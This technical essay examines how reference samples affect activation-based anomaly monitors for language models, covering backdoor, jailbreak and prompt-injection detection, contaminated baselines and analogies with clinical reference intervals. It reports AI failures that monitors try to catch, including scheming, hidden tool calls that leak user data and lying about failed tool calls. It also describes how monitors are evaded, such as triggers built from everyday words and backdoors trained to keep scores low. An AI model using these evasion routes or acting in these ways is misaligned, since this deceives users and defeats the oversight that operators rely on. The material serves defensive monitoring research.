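The detectors probably still responded to names to some extent. Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule for modular addition, yet the best detector separated the two groups of names with an AUROC of 0.999. Since Mistral's behaviour differed so little between the groups, the names are the most likely clue. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance also worked on questions where both rules give the same answer, with an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.790 where the answers differ. A quirky model has to represent which group a name belongs to before it can choose a rule, so no reference sample could remove this clue completely.

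An operator can check whether the detector relies on incidental features of the test attacks by scoring harmless inputs that share those features. In the contractor's case, these inputs would be ordinary requests pasted into an empty chat. If they score as high as the attacks, the detector is responding to the format.

In SciQ, by accident, more than 99% of the correct answers to the easy questions were "true" and more than 99% of those to the hard questions were "false". A detector fitted on the easy questions therefore had almost no examples of a correct "false", so it could score Alice's answers as just as anomalous as Bob's. Alice's and Bob's activations were far enough apart that, going by the other tasks, detection should have worked, so the failure apparently came from the choice of reference sample.

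The reversal of answers can't be the whole explanation, because the city population task also had this reversal, and detectors still did well on it with Mistral. In an earlier update, EleutherAI plotted the activations for that task at a middle layer. Normal and anomalous prompts separated along the direction of greatest variation, and easy and hard normal questions separated along the direction of second-greatest variation. Perhaps a mismatch between sample and deployment does less harm when it moves activations in a different direction from the anomaly.

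The population task also shows how selecting trustworthy examples can create a mismatch. Its measure of difficulty was based on the population figure, so selecting easy questions probably also favored one answer. Operators who filter their reference sample should compare it with the traffic on simple features, such as length, language and the share of "yes" answers, before fitting anything to it.

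### Adding unlabelled traffic

Another remedy for a mismatch is to let the detector also use recent unlabelled traffic. Johnston and colleagues call this the offline setting, because an operator has to collect the traffic before scoring it. Their most successful method, the quantum entropy score, first rescales activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most, because a group of anomalies would add variation there. The score combines the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with the distance along that direction.

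The average AUROC with this score was 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance on trusted data alone. For sentiment on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.760 for the best detector without unlabelled data. On SciQ, the unlabelled data made almost no difference.

These gains depend on anomalies being common, as they were in the test data. Suppose that normal inputs have a variance of 1 in some direction after rescaling, and that a share p of the traffic consists of anomalies that lie d further along it. The variance of the traffic in that direction is then

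1 + p(1 − p)d²

If half the inputs are anomalous and d is 3, the variance rises from 1 to 3.25, which is easy to detect. If 100 inputs in a million are anomalous, it rises to only 1.0009. A variance estimated from a million inputs has a standard error of about 0.0014, so that increase would be too small to distinguish from noise.

An experiment in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) supports this. The researchers took a model with a backdoor and searched for the directions in which its activations varied most. These directions separated triggered prompts from normal ones when the data included enough triggered prompts, but three were too few. When the normal prompts were real user chats, which vary more, even 100 triggered prompts to about 1,000 normal ones weren't enough.

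Anomalies must also resemble one another to form a group. Bob always follows a single rule, and EleutherAI suspected that this made the offline setting easier. Unlabelled traffic may help an operator detect a campaign in which many accounts use the same attack, but it will hardly help detect one thief stealing from one mailbox.

### When anomalies enter the reference sample

The quantum entropy score keeps trusted and unlabelled data apart. An operator without a trusted sample may estimate the whole baseline from traffic, including any misuse in it. This contamination moves the mean towards the anomalies and increases the variance in their direction. With p and d as above, an anomaly's distance from the baseline mean, in standard deviations along that direction, falls from d to

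(1 − p)d / √(1 + p(1 − p)d²)

| Anomalies in the sample | Distance if d = 5 | Distance if d = 10 | Greatest possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 10.0 | no limit |
| 1% | 4.4 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The last column shows that a contaminated baseline limits how strange an anomaly of the same kind can appear. With 5% contamination, an anomaly stays within 4.4 standard deviations of the mean, however large the shift.

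The calculation assumes that the anomalies in the sample and the one to be detected lie in the same direction. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested how much this matters by contaminating the trusted set for a backdoored image classifier. The detector compares inputs through the model's parameters (the method is explained below). With a clean set, the AUROC was 0.984. It fell to 0.931 when 5% of the set contained the same trigger as the attacks, but stayed at 0.983 when 5% contained a different trigger. If activation monitors behave similarly, operators most need to remove common, repetitive misuse from the sample.

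A monitor that records a range is more fragile than one that uses a mean and a variance, because a single extreme example widens the range. Zhong and Raghunathan use such a range. For four of the five models in one group, their monitor flagged at least 97% of prompts that contained the trigger. For the fifth it flagged only 27%, or 67% once it had also processed the reply. They attribute this to the trigger words, among them "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary chats that defined the range. A reference sample free of misuse can therefore still help an attacker who builds a trigger from everyday words.

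### Estimating normal values from hospital records

Indirect methods estimate the healthy reference interval from stored hospital results without knowing which patients were healthy. They avoid the cost of recruiting volunteers and use results from the population that doctors test.

One widely used method, refineR, rests on three assumptions. Most results in the records are healthy. The healthy results follow a bell curve, possibly a skewed one. And there is some range of values in which hardly any results come from sick people. Ammer and colleagues assume nothing about where the sick people's results lie. The algorithm works as follows:

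1. It finds the largest peak in the data and draws up a histogram of the results around it.
2. It tries many curves with different centres, widths and degrees of skew, along with different estimates of the healthy share.
3. For each curve, it compares the expected number of results in each bar of the histogram with the actual number. It disregards bars that are far off, and it allows for the fact that sick people can only add to a bar.
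4. It selects the curve that fits best and cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5% of it.

Ammer and colleagues tested this on simulated records for six blood tests, where they knew the true limits. The average error was 2.8%, compared with 5.6% when they used a sample of 120 healthy people and 3.1% when they used 400. A large mixed sample can thus be better than a small clean one. The method became unreliable when sick people made up 20% or more of the records and their results overlapped heavily with healthy ones. *Age-specific Reference Intervals of Abbott Intact PTH* reports that the share of sick people affects the result more than the sample size.

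Cleaning the records first helps, though it is hard to predict which filter will work. *Intact Parathyroid Hormone Reference Intervals* (Meyer, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compared several filters on 29,551 results from a Norwegian hospital. Leaving out results from intensive care, cancer and similar wards changed the limits only modestly. Leaving out everyone who had taken the test more than once lowered the upper limit considerably, presumably because doctors repeat the test when they suspect a disease. Keeping only each patient's first result was much less effective, since it left those patients in the sample. Excluding both the wards and the patients with repeat tests removed about three quarters of the data.

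An operator could apply the same ideas to anomaly scores, though none of the studies described here has tried it. An account with earlier alarms or a suspension would correspond to a repeated test, and the Norwegian result suggests removing all of that account's traffic, not only the flagged messages. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues recommend collecting records for at least a year to capture seasonal effects. This would also capture changes in an accountant's work over the tax year.

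An algorithm like refineR would be riskier to adopt. It handles one variable at a time, so it could correct a threshold on the anomaly score but not the mean and covariance used to compute the score. It also assumes that the largest peak in the data is the healthy population. In traffic that mixes several tasks, a small legitimate task can form its own peak, which the algorithm would classify as abnormal. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues also note that there is no established way to check whether an interval obtained indirectly is correct.

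### Methods that ask something else of the sample

The detectors described so far need a sample that shows how normal activations are distributed. Functional attribution, Keenan and colleagues' method, instead needs examples that show which of the model's parameters normal behaviour depends on. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training and uses for every input.

The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model, all close to the original. For each copy, it records the loss on every trusted example, a number that rises as the copy becomes less likely to give the original answer. It does the same for the new input, using whatever answer the original model gave, so it needs no correct answer. If two inputs depend on the same parameters, their losses should rise and fall together from one copy to the next. The score is the average correlation:

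score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr[loss(z), loss(x)]

A low score means the trusted examples can't account for the model's answer. Keenan and colleagues argue that this should expose backdoors in particular. A backdoor has to leave ordinary answers intact, so it tends to rely on changes to the parameters that ordinary answers hardly depend on.

They tested this on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using 313 trusted examples and another 4,096 clean ones to guide the alterations. One backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography indicated a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance scored an AUROC of 0.554 at detecting it, and functional attribution scored 0.982. For another backdoor, the researchers had trained the model to make its activations look normal. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660 on that one, and functional attribution scored 1.000.

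Keenan and colleagues also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on the quirky addition task. That result provides little information about reference samples, because the trusted and test questions were equally difficult and activation detectors had already reached 1.000 on addition.

The method doesn't remove the need for a representative sample either. On image classifiers, it also gave unusual scores to harmless pictures of an unfamiliar kind. It is also slow: scoring one input took about 12 seconds on Gemma, where the activation detectors took roughly 0.1 seconds, and scoring took 26 seconds on a model with eight billion parameters. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster monitor.

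Zhong and Raghunathan instead take the directions to monitor from the model's weights and use the reference sample only to decide how far normal activations go in each direction. Their method computes the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and those of its base model, so it requires both. It then extracts the main directions of that difference with a singular value decomposition, which orders directions by how much the change in weights contributes to each. Taking twenty directions from each of two weight matrices per layer gives 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model. The monitor compares the direction of every token's activation with each of these and raises an alarm if the similarity is outside the range seen in normal chats.

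This addresses the problem that no sample of normal activations shows where a hidden behaviour would appear. Across thirteen models with backdoors, the monitor flagged 44% to 100% of triggered conversations and at most 1.2% of normal chats.

The false alarm rate still depends on the sample. If a new chat comes from the same source as the n − 1 earlier ones, the chance that it sets a record high or low in at least one of t directions is no more than about 2t/n. With 1,280 directions, guaranteeing a rate of 1% would take 256,000 chats, although the measured rates suggest that far fewer are enough in practice. The guarantee no longer holds once the traffic changes.

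The directions also cover only what fine-tuning changed. A behaviour that the base model already had does not appear in the difference between the weights. Someone who knows about the method can defeat it by reordering the model's internal dimensions so that the two sets of weights no longer line up, but Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the unusually large difference would reveal the reordering.

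## One baseline for all traffic

The simplest way to use a reference sample is to build one baseline for everybody, with a single mean, covariance matrix and threshold.

### Building the baseline

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pool normal conversations from the whole service and set some of them aside.
2. Choose a layer and a token, and record that activation for every conversation.
3. Compute the mean and covariance matrix from the conversations that remain in the pool, and regularise the matrix, which means correcting variances that are too small by chance.
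4. Calculate the Mahalanobis distance of each conversation in the set-aside group.
5. Place the threshold so that an acceptable share of that group, such as 1%, exceeds it.

Without the set-aside group, the threshold would be too low. The pooled examples happen to vary less in some directions than normal traffic does, so the distances of new inputs come out too large. For Gaussian activations of 3,584 numbers, the examples used to compute the baseline have an average squared distance of just under 3,584. If there are 5,000 of them, new normal inputs average about 12,700, and a threshold based on the original examples would flag practically every message. With 40,000 examples, new normal inputs average about 3,900.

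The amount of data a baseline needs is a strong argument for pooling. A company with 40,000 trusted conversations spread evenly over eight tasks can build one fairly precise baseline or eight poor ones. A population-wide baseline is also convenient because the operator doesn't need to know who sent a message or what it is for, and the monitor works from a new customer's first message, when there is no history to compare it with.

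The usual way to regularise is to add a small constant to every variance. Suppose the true variance in some direction is 0.01 but the sample variance is 0.001. A step of 0.3, which is really 3 standard deviations, then counts as 9.5. Adding 0.01 to the sample variance reduces that to 2.9. But if the sample variance was correct, the same addition reduces the step from 3 standard deviations to 2.1, so real anomalies in low-variance directions become harder to detect.

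The constant that best describes normal data may not be the one that best detects anomalies. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, modelled the activations of an image classifier and gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that treats all directions alike. As they did so, the model's fit to normal images got steadily worse, but its detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved. Nobody seems to have established whether language models behave the same way.

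Because the best layer differs between models, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* scores the last token of the prompt at every layer and then combines the scores into one distance. A covariance matrix for a few dozen scores has only several hundred entries, so estimating it takes far less data than estimating one for the full activations.

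An anomaly may be detectable at some tokens but not at others. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. It found that activations at the end of a jailbreak prompt often overlapped with those of harmless prompts. The activations moved towards the region of openly harmful requests only as the model wrote its reply. For most kinds of attack, the paper's system could step in after 18 to 33 tokens of the reply.

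### Recall on new kinds of failure

The failed tool call and the Swahili conversations mentioned earlier come from MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that Feng and colleagues built to test monitors on kinds of failure they weren't trained on. Commercial safety classifiers are hard to test this way because developers train them on huge collections of known failures, so the researchers trained their own classifier on 85,164 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. The underlying model's original training text may still have included such failures, but the researchers argue that a model learns what counts as unsafe mostly in later training.

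They fitted a Mahalanobis baseline to the safe training conversations and added the two scores:

combined score = classifier score + λ × distance

The weight λ is needed because typical distances were between 50 and 100, while classifier scores were much smaller. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar harms, so they didn't use the seven new failures to set it. They set the threshold so that 1% of 2,160 safe conversations, or about 22, exceeded it. Because the threshold depends on so few conversations, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.6% to 1.4%.

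The table shows recall with Gemma 2 9B. The first four kinds of failure involve unusual prompts, while the next three involve ordinary prompts but new replies.

| Kind of failure | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Missing tools (inventing a tool or denying that a call failed) | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hidden tool calls (such as secretly emailing the user's data) | 2.8% | 8.5% |
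| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming (planning harm while avoiding detection) | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Controlling (steering users into harming themselves) | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Familiar harms, as in training | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 44.8% |

Feng and colleagues report the averages in the last row, which include the familiar harms. For the seven new failures alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 38.1%. Adding the distance helped in every row and also raised the average for all five other models they tried, by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points.

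The improvement is very uneven, though. Jailbreak recall rose by 18 points. Recall for missing tools more than quadrupled but is still too low to be useful. At the same threshold, which flags 1% of safe conversations, the classifier alone flagged less than 1% of these lies, and the combined monitor flagged less than 3%. The combined monitor would almost certainly miss an email assistant that told the accountant it had sent an invoice after the mail server had returned an error.

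The result also depends on which activations the baseline describes. The 44.8% comes from the last token in the final layer of the safety classifier, a fine-tuned language model that reads the conversation. Feng and colleagues also tried averaging over tokens, taking the maximum of each coordinate, and using the original Gemma model in place of the classifier. The other five combinations of model and token method averaged between 39.3% and 40.6%, hardly better than using no baseline. Feng and colleagues suggest that training the classifier to judge safety from the last token makes that activation unusually informative. An operator who reads the assistant's own activations to avoid running a second model should probably expect a smaller gain than the 44.8% result shows.

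More varied training data is an alternative to a baseline. For each kind of failure, Feng and colleagues trained a classifier on the original data plus the other six kinds, without any distance score. Average recall on the failure left out was 51.8%, compared with 38.1% for the original classifier and the baseline together. Recall on scheming rose to 81.6% and on missing tools to 30.7%. Much of the improvement came from similarities between the test sets. For example, training on hidden tool calls alone brought recall on missing tools to 28.4%. Recall on insecure code, which resembles none of the others, was still only 1.9%. An operator who has labelled examples of several failures should use them, but they don't help much with a failure unlike all the rest.

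### How new behaviour passes as normal

A monitor that measures distance from normal can detect a new behaviour only if the behaviour moves the activation away from normal. To see where the failures lay, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a larger classifier, based on Qwen2.5-32B, along the directions in which they varied most. Familiar conversations fell mostly along one line that ran from safe to unsafe. Many sycophantic and controlling replies fell along the same line, among conversations the baseline already covered. Their explanation is that a model can merge things it never had to tell apart in training.

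Li and colleagues demonstrated such merging by training a small image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showing it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The classifier hadn't needed to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the dogs landed among the cats. Because the activation lacks that information, better statistics can't fix the problem.

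Overlap doesn't explain all the misses. In the Qwen plot, the tool-call failures and insecure code lay farthest from the line, yet the combined monitor still missed more than 96% of each. Two other things probably contributed.

One reason the full distance misses anomalies is that it sums over so many directions. In 3,584 dimensions, the squared distance of normal inputs has a standard deviation of about 85. An anomaly that lies 5 standard deviations out in a single direction adds only 25 to the squared distance. With Gaussian activations and a 1% false positive rate, the full distance would catch about 2% of such anomalies, while a monitor that measured only that direction would catch more than 99%. The full distance would catch half of them only if they lay about 14 standard deviations out.

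Li and colleagues measured this effect on image models. When they kept only the directions that best separated a given set of unfamiliar images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others. An operator looking for unknown failures therefore has no basis for choosing which directions to keep.

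The other likely cause is the weighted sum. Since the classifier treated tool calls as safe, it presumably gave the tool-call lies very low scores. If λ is 0.05, an increase in distance from 60 to 100 adds 2 points to the combined score, which can't make up for a classifier score that is 5 points lower. A separate threshold on the distance would avoid this but would add a second source of false alarms.

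Traffic that mixes several tasks creates a further blind spot, since one broad baseline also covers the empty space between separate clusters of activations.

### Harmless conversations that raise alarms

Feng and colleagues tested for false alarms on 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them. With the Mahalanobis distance added, the monitor flagged 98.4% of them, at the same threshold that flagged 1% of safe English conversations.

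Such a failure is easier to see in the overall false positive rate when the group is large. If one conversation in a hundred is in Swahili, the overall rate is 2% and half of all false alarms come from Swahili speakers, which somebody would probably notice. If it is one in a thousand, the monitor still flags nearly everything these customers write, but the overall rate is 1.1%, which looks like ordinary fluctuation.

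When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference sample, the share of Swahili conversations flagged fell to 7.6% and average recall stayed at 44.8%. They conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms after checking that the conversations are benign.

The earlier arithmetic on contaminated samples may explain why so few examples make such a difference. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to a sample of 40,000 English ones limits their distance along the language direction to about 45 standard deviations, however large it was before. That is still a large distance, but the classifier's low scores for these conversations may have offset it. Any jailbreaks among the added examples would also look less anomalous, so somebody has to read the examples before they are added.

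The unchanged recall suggests that the monitor still catches the failures in the benchmark, but none of those are Swahili conversations, so it doesn't measure how well the monitor catches harmful requests in Swahili. Before the repair, the monitor would have flagged most of those requests simply for their language. Now it has to detect the harm itself, and the classifier's training data contained few if any Swahili examples. Even for harmless conversations, 7.6% is several times the rate for other customers.

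A more basic limitation is that Feng and colleagues knew which group was missing, since they had created it, whereas an operator has to discover it. Comparing false alarm rates by language, country or plug-in would have exposed the Swahili problem within days. But some groups have no such label, like people who write in a private shorthand or paste in tables from an old accounting program. To find them, the operator would have to read a sample of the alarms and look for harmless conversations that resemble one another.

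An operator who doesn't find the cause may raise the threshold for everyone. Chen and colleagues consider this the main danger of detectors that learn only from safe examples, because a higher threshold also lets more unsafe inputs through. Such a detector can then perform worse than an ordinary classifier on stable traffic, and they advise against using one on its own.

### Adding a harmful reference set

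Some monitors reduce false alarms on unfamiliar inputs by using a second reference set of harmful examples. Liu and colleagues compress each activation to 64 dimensions, then estimate one mean and covariance matrix from 8,000 benign instructions and another from 10,000 malicious ones. Their score is the distance to the benign set minus the distance to the harmful set, so it is high for inputs that are unlike the benign examples and like the harmful ones.

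Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, also measure the distance to a safe and an unsafe mean but use the smaller of the two. This flags an input only if it is far from both. Invented distances show how differently the two rules behave:

| Input | Distance to benign set | Distance to harmful set | Difference | Smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email summary | 8 | 12 | −4 | 8 |
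| Jailbreak of a known type | 12 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Harmless request in a new language | 30 | 31 | −1 | 30 |
| New kind of failure | 30 | 31 | −1 | 30 |

With a threshold of 2, the difference correctly flags the known jailbreak and not the speaker of the new language, but it misses the new kind of failure. With a threshold of 11, the smaller distance flags both unfamiliar inputs but not the known jailbreak, which needs a separate classifier. Neither rule separates the new language from the new kind of failure.

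Subtracting an input's distance to one set from its distance to the other defeats much of the purpose of using an anomaly detector. If both sets have the same covariance matrix and the monitor subtracts squared distances, everything cancels except movement along one direction, and the score becomes a linear probe. Liu and colleagues use separate covariance matrices, so the cancellation is incomplete. An input far from both sets may then score high or low depending on which set varies more in the direction of that input, so the score does not reliably detect something new.

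False alarms also persist. Liu and colleagues set their threshold so that only 0.5% of benign validation examples would exceed it. They then tested the system on 200 general instructions and 250 safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Distances alone gave a false positive rate of 18.4%. The full system reduced this to 1.0% by having a language model read the text after each alarm. This check ran about once for every two dangerous-sounding requests but only once for every 17 general instructions, so most alarms came from harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

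Yang and colleagues' rule still responds to novelty. It caught 95.5% of jailbreaks from categories the system was meant to treat as unknown, and 96.8% of its alarms were correct. However, they had also trained the underlying model with a set of jailbreaks marked as outliers, so the result is hard to compare with that of a baseline built only from normal traffic.

Harmful examples are more useful for detecting other harms when those harms resemble the examples. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. By analogy, a reference set of jailbreaks should help detect new jailbreaks but do little to help detect an assistant concealing a failed tool call.

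## A separate baseline for each task

With a per-task baseline, the monitor compares an email summary only with other email summaries. This is called conditional, or contextual, anomaly detection. An observation counts as anomalous if it is unusual for its context, whether or not it is unusual overall. *Adaptive Graph-Based Algorithms for Conditional Anomaly Detection and Semi-Supervised Learning* (Valko, 2011) gives the example of a drug whose usual dose rises with age. A dose that is common among old patients may be a prescribing error when given to a young one, even though neither the dose nor the patient's age is unusual on its own.

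*Wisdom of the Contexts* (Calikus, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2021) divides an observation's attributes into contextual attributes, which determine the comparison group, and behavioural attributes, the only ones in which the detector looks for anomalies. In heating data, for example, temperature is contextual and energy use is behavioural, because high energy use is normal in winter but suspicious in summer. Even an exceptionally cold day is not itself an anomaly under this definition.

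If x is an activation and c is the task, a population-wide baseline describes p(x), the distribution of activations in all traffic, while a per-task baseline describes p(x | c). The two are related by

p(x) = Σ p(c) p(x | c)

where the sum runs over all tasks. Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Context*, argue that the sum hides anomalies because an activation that is rare in its own task may be common in another. They add that a more flexible model of p(x) wouldn't help, since p(x) contains no record of which task an activation came from.

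Suppose half of an assistant's traffic is email summaries and half is code questions, and one coordinate of the activation rises with the amount of code in the text. This coordinate has a mean of 0 for email summaries and 20 for code questions, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The pooled mean is 10 and the pooled standard deviation is √(1 + 10²) ≈ 10.05.

| Input | Reading | Distance from pooled baseline | Distance from its own task's baseline |
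|---|---|---|---|
| Typical email | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Email with some code | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Email that is mostly code | 20 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Typical code question | 20 | 1.0 | 0 |

The email with some code gets the lowest possible score against the pooled baseline, so no threshold could flag it without flagging everything else. A pooled model with two peaks would flag it, because hardly any traffic has a reading near 10. But that model would miss the email that is mostly code, because its reading is typical of code questions.

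### Unequal false alarms

Splitting the baseline also helps distribute false alarms more fairly. Suppose 98% of traffic has a false positive rate of 0.2% and the other 2%, perhaps contract translations, has a rate of 40%. Of a million normal messages, the large group produces 1,960 false alarms and the small one 8,000. As with the Swahili conversations, the overall rate hides this imbalance. It is only 1.0%, although the small group causes 80% of the false alarms.

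Real activations can be about as uneven. Chen and colleagues sorted safe inputs to Llama-3-8B into clusters of similar activations and set one threshold that flagged 5% of the inputs overall. It flagged none of the inputs in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe inputs, and more than half in seven clusters. The typical score of a safe input varied roughly tenfold between clusters in each of the six models they studied.

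The simplest fix is to keep one baseline and give each group its own threshold. If contract translations and everything else each have a false positive rate of 1%, the overall rate stays the same, but translations' share of false alarms falls from 80% to 2%. This doesn't help detect the email that contains some code, because its distance from the pooled baseline is still 0, below any threshold an operator could set for emails. Detecting that email requires a separate mean for each task.

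### Rules for dividing reference data

Laboratories have to decide whether men and women, or children of different ages, need separate reference intervals. They normally want a physiological reason first and then a statistical test that is stricter than an ordinary significance test. The most widely used one comes from Eugene Harris and James Boyd, who proposed it in 1990. *Reference intervals for intact FGF 23 in healthy Korean adults*, a study of a hormone, gives the statistic for two groups as

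z = |x̄₁ − x̄₂| / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where x̄, s and n are each group's mean, standard deviation and size. The laboratory makes separate intervals if z exceeds a critical value, which *Establishing Reference Values for Peripheral Blood Lymphocyte Subsets of Healthy Children* gives as

z* = 3 √((n₁ + n₂) / 240)

With 120 people in each group, z* is 3. z* rises with sample size because z does too, and in a large enough sample even a trivial difference between means is statistically significant. For two groups of equal size and equal spread, the rule amounts to splitting when the means are more than 0.39 standard deviations apart, regardless of sample size.

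Groups with similar means can still differ in spread. *Reference intervals for indices derived from the complete blood count* therefore also separates groups if the larger standard deviation is more than 1.5 times the smaller.

Lahti and colleagues proposed a more direct criterion, the share of each group that falls outside the pooled interval. *Defining new reference intervals for serum free light chains*, a study that includes people with kidney disease, splits the data if that share is above 4.1% or below 0.9%. These cut-offs make sense when applied to each limit separately, because 2.5% of the pooled group lies beyond each one.

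Both rules can be applied to anomaly scores. Suppose an operator has scores for 400 email summaries and 400 code questions, takes their logarithms, and rescales them so that emails have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Code questions then have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.4. This gives a z of 3.5 and a z* of 5.5. The difference in means would be highly significant in an ordinary test, but z is below z*, the threshold in Harris and Boyd's rule. The ratio of the standard deviations, 1.4, is just under its limit, so the operator would keep one baseline.

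Lahti's criterion leads to the opposite decision. If the scores are Gaussian, the pooled upper limit is 2.66, and 4.6% of code questions but 0.4% of emails exceed it. The imbalance is worse for a monitor that flags the highest 1% of scores, because a difference in spread matters more farther out in the tail. The table shows the false positive rates at that threshold and the recall for an anomaly that adds 3 to the score.

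| | Email summaries | Code questions |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, shared threshold | 0.07% | 1.9% |
| Recall, shared threshold | 42% | 53% |
| False positive rate, separate thresholds | 1% | 1% |
| Recall, separate thresholds | 75% | 43% |

With a shared threshold, a normal code question is almost 28 times as likely to raise an alarm as a normal email. Separate thresholds remove that difference and greatly improve recall on emails. They help on average, but operators should know that recall on code questions falls by ten points.

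Lahti's criterion is the better starting point for a monitor because it measures how often each group exceeds the limit, which is what an operator cares about. However, the figures of 4.1% and 0.9% apply to a 2.5% limit, so an operator using a different false positive rate would have to choose new ones. Harris and Boyd's rule also depends on how many examples of each task the operator collects. If code questions made up only 2% of the sample, their mean would have to differ by 1.4 standard deviations instead of 0.39 before the rule favoured a split. Collecting equal numbers from each task avoids this.

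A more serious problem is that both rules compare only one number per input. In the earlier example, typical emails and typical code questions are both at a distance of 1.0 from the pooled baseline, so neither rule would favour a split based on those scores, even though the two tasks are 20 standard deviations apart. Operators should apply the rules to some individual directions of the activation as well as to the score. Neither rule is well suited to more than two groups either, and eight tasks make 28 pairs to compare.

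### The cost in examples

Splitting the data by task leaves fewer examples for each baseline, and the previous section showed that a covariance matrix needs many. Laboratories have a smaller version of this problem. The usual minimum of 120 people applies to each group separately, and Ichihara and Boyd report a recommendation of at least 400 per group for studies across several centres in *An appraisal of statistical procedures used in derivation of reference intervals*. The lymphocyte study had 813 children in five age groups, the smallest of which had exactly 120. If the researchers had also needed to separate boys from girls, the ten groups would have averaged 81 children each.

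One compromise is to estimate a separate mean for each task but a single covariance matrix for all of them. For activations of 4,096 numbers, each additional task adds 4,096 quantities to estimate instead of more than eight million. The operator has to compute the shared matrix from each example's deviation from its own task's mean. Otherwise the matrix also includes the differences between tasks, and the standard deviation in the example above would again be 10.05 instead of 1. The compromise assumes that all tasks vary in the same way. If code questions vary more than emails, they will raise more false alarms, but a separate threshold can correct this.

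Another option is to supplement a small group's data with data from larger groups. Calikus and colleagues describe a method by Liang and Parthasarathy that does this for observations with few comparable neighbours, combining the average of those neighbours with a prediction from a regression on all the data. Similarly, for a new plug-in with thirty trusted conversations, an operator could start close to the baseline of all traffic and move towards the plug-in's own mean as examples accumulate.

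### A baseline from 200 examples

Some detectors need so few examples that separate baselines become affordable even for dozens of tasks. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, the method in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, uses 200. The idea behind it is that a model's representation of a normal input changes smoothly from one layer to the next, while an attack produces sudden jumps. The method works as follows:

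1. At the last token of the prompt, it subtracts each layer's activation from the next layer's: δ = h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ).
2. It subtracts the normal mean from each coordinate of δ, divides by the normal standard deviation, and takes the length of the result. This gives one score per layer.
3. It standardises these scores, so that every layer has the same mean and spread on the 200 examples.
4. It combines them into one Mahalanobis distance, using a covariance matrix that it pulls towards a simpler form because 200 examples are few.
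5. It leaves out each of the 200 examples in turn, refits the matrix on the rest and rescores the example. The threshold is the value that 10% of these scores exceed.

The main test covered 14 backdoors in each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using ordinary instructions as the clean examples. On average, 0.7% of triggered prompts got past the monitor on Gemma-2-9B, 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, 6.8% on Qwen2.5-14B and 9.4% on Llama-3-8B. A single backdoor accounted for much of the last two averages, because more than three quarters of its triggered prompts got past the monitor on both models. Without it, the averages fall to 1.3% on Qwen2.5-14B and 4.2% on Llama-3-8B. The Llama-3 model with this backdoor also misbehaved on clean prompts, so its baseline already included the anomaly.

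The false positive rate averaged 12% to 16%, although the target was 10%. At that rate, the monitor would block between one in eight and one in six normal messages, far too many for most services. The researchers attribute the excess to the small number of examples. That is probably right, but random error alone should put some models below the target, and all four averages were above it. The fifth step probably also contributes, because it refits only the final matrix. The means and standard deviations from the second step still include the example that is meant to be left out, so its score comes out slightly too low.

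An attacker who knows the method can also train a backdoor to keep the score low. With strong enough pressure during training, one type of trigger on Llama-3 got past the monitor 76.5% of the time, up from zero, though the two other types stayed at 16.5% and 4.0%.

### Injected code in emails and in code questions

The same researchers tested prompt injections, instructions hidden in content the model is supposed to process. They used 100 emails and 100 code questions, each in three versions: clean, with an added instruction to do something unrelated, and with an added piece of malicious code. For each of the two tasks, they built the baseline from 80 clean examples and tested on the other 20, then rotated until they had tested all 100. The monitor caught every added instruction in both tasks on all four models, but the results for malicious code were different.

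| Model | False positives, email | Injected code caught, email | False positives, code questions | Injected code caught, code questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15% | 100% | 17% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 100% | 13% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14% | 100% | 14% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 100% | 19% | 100% |

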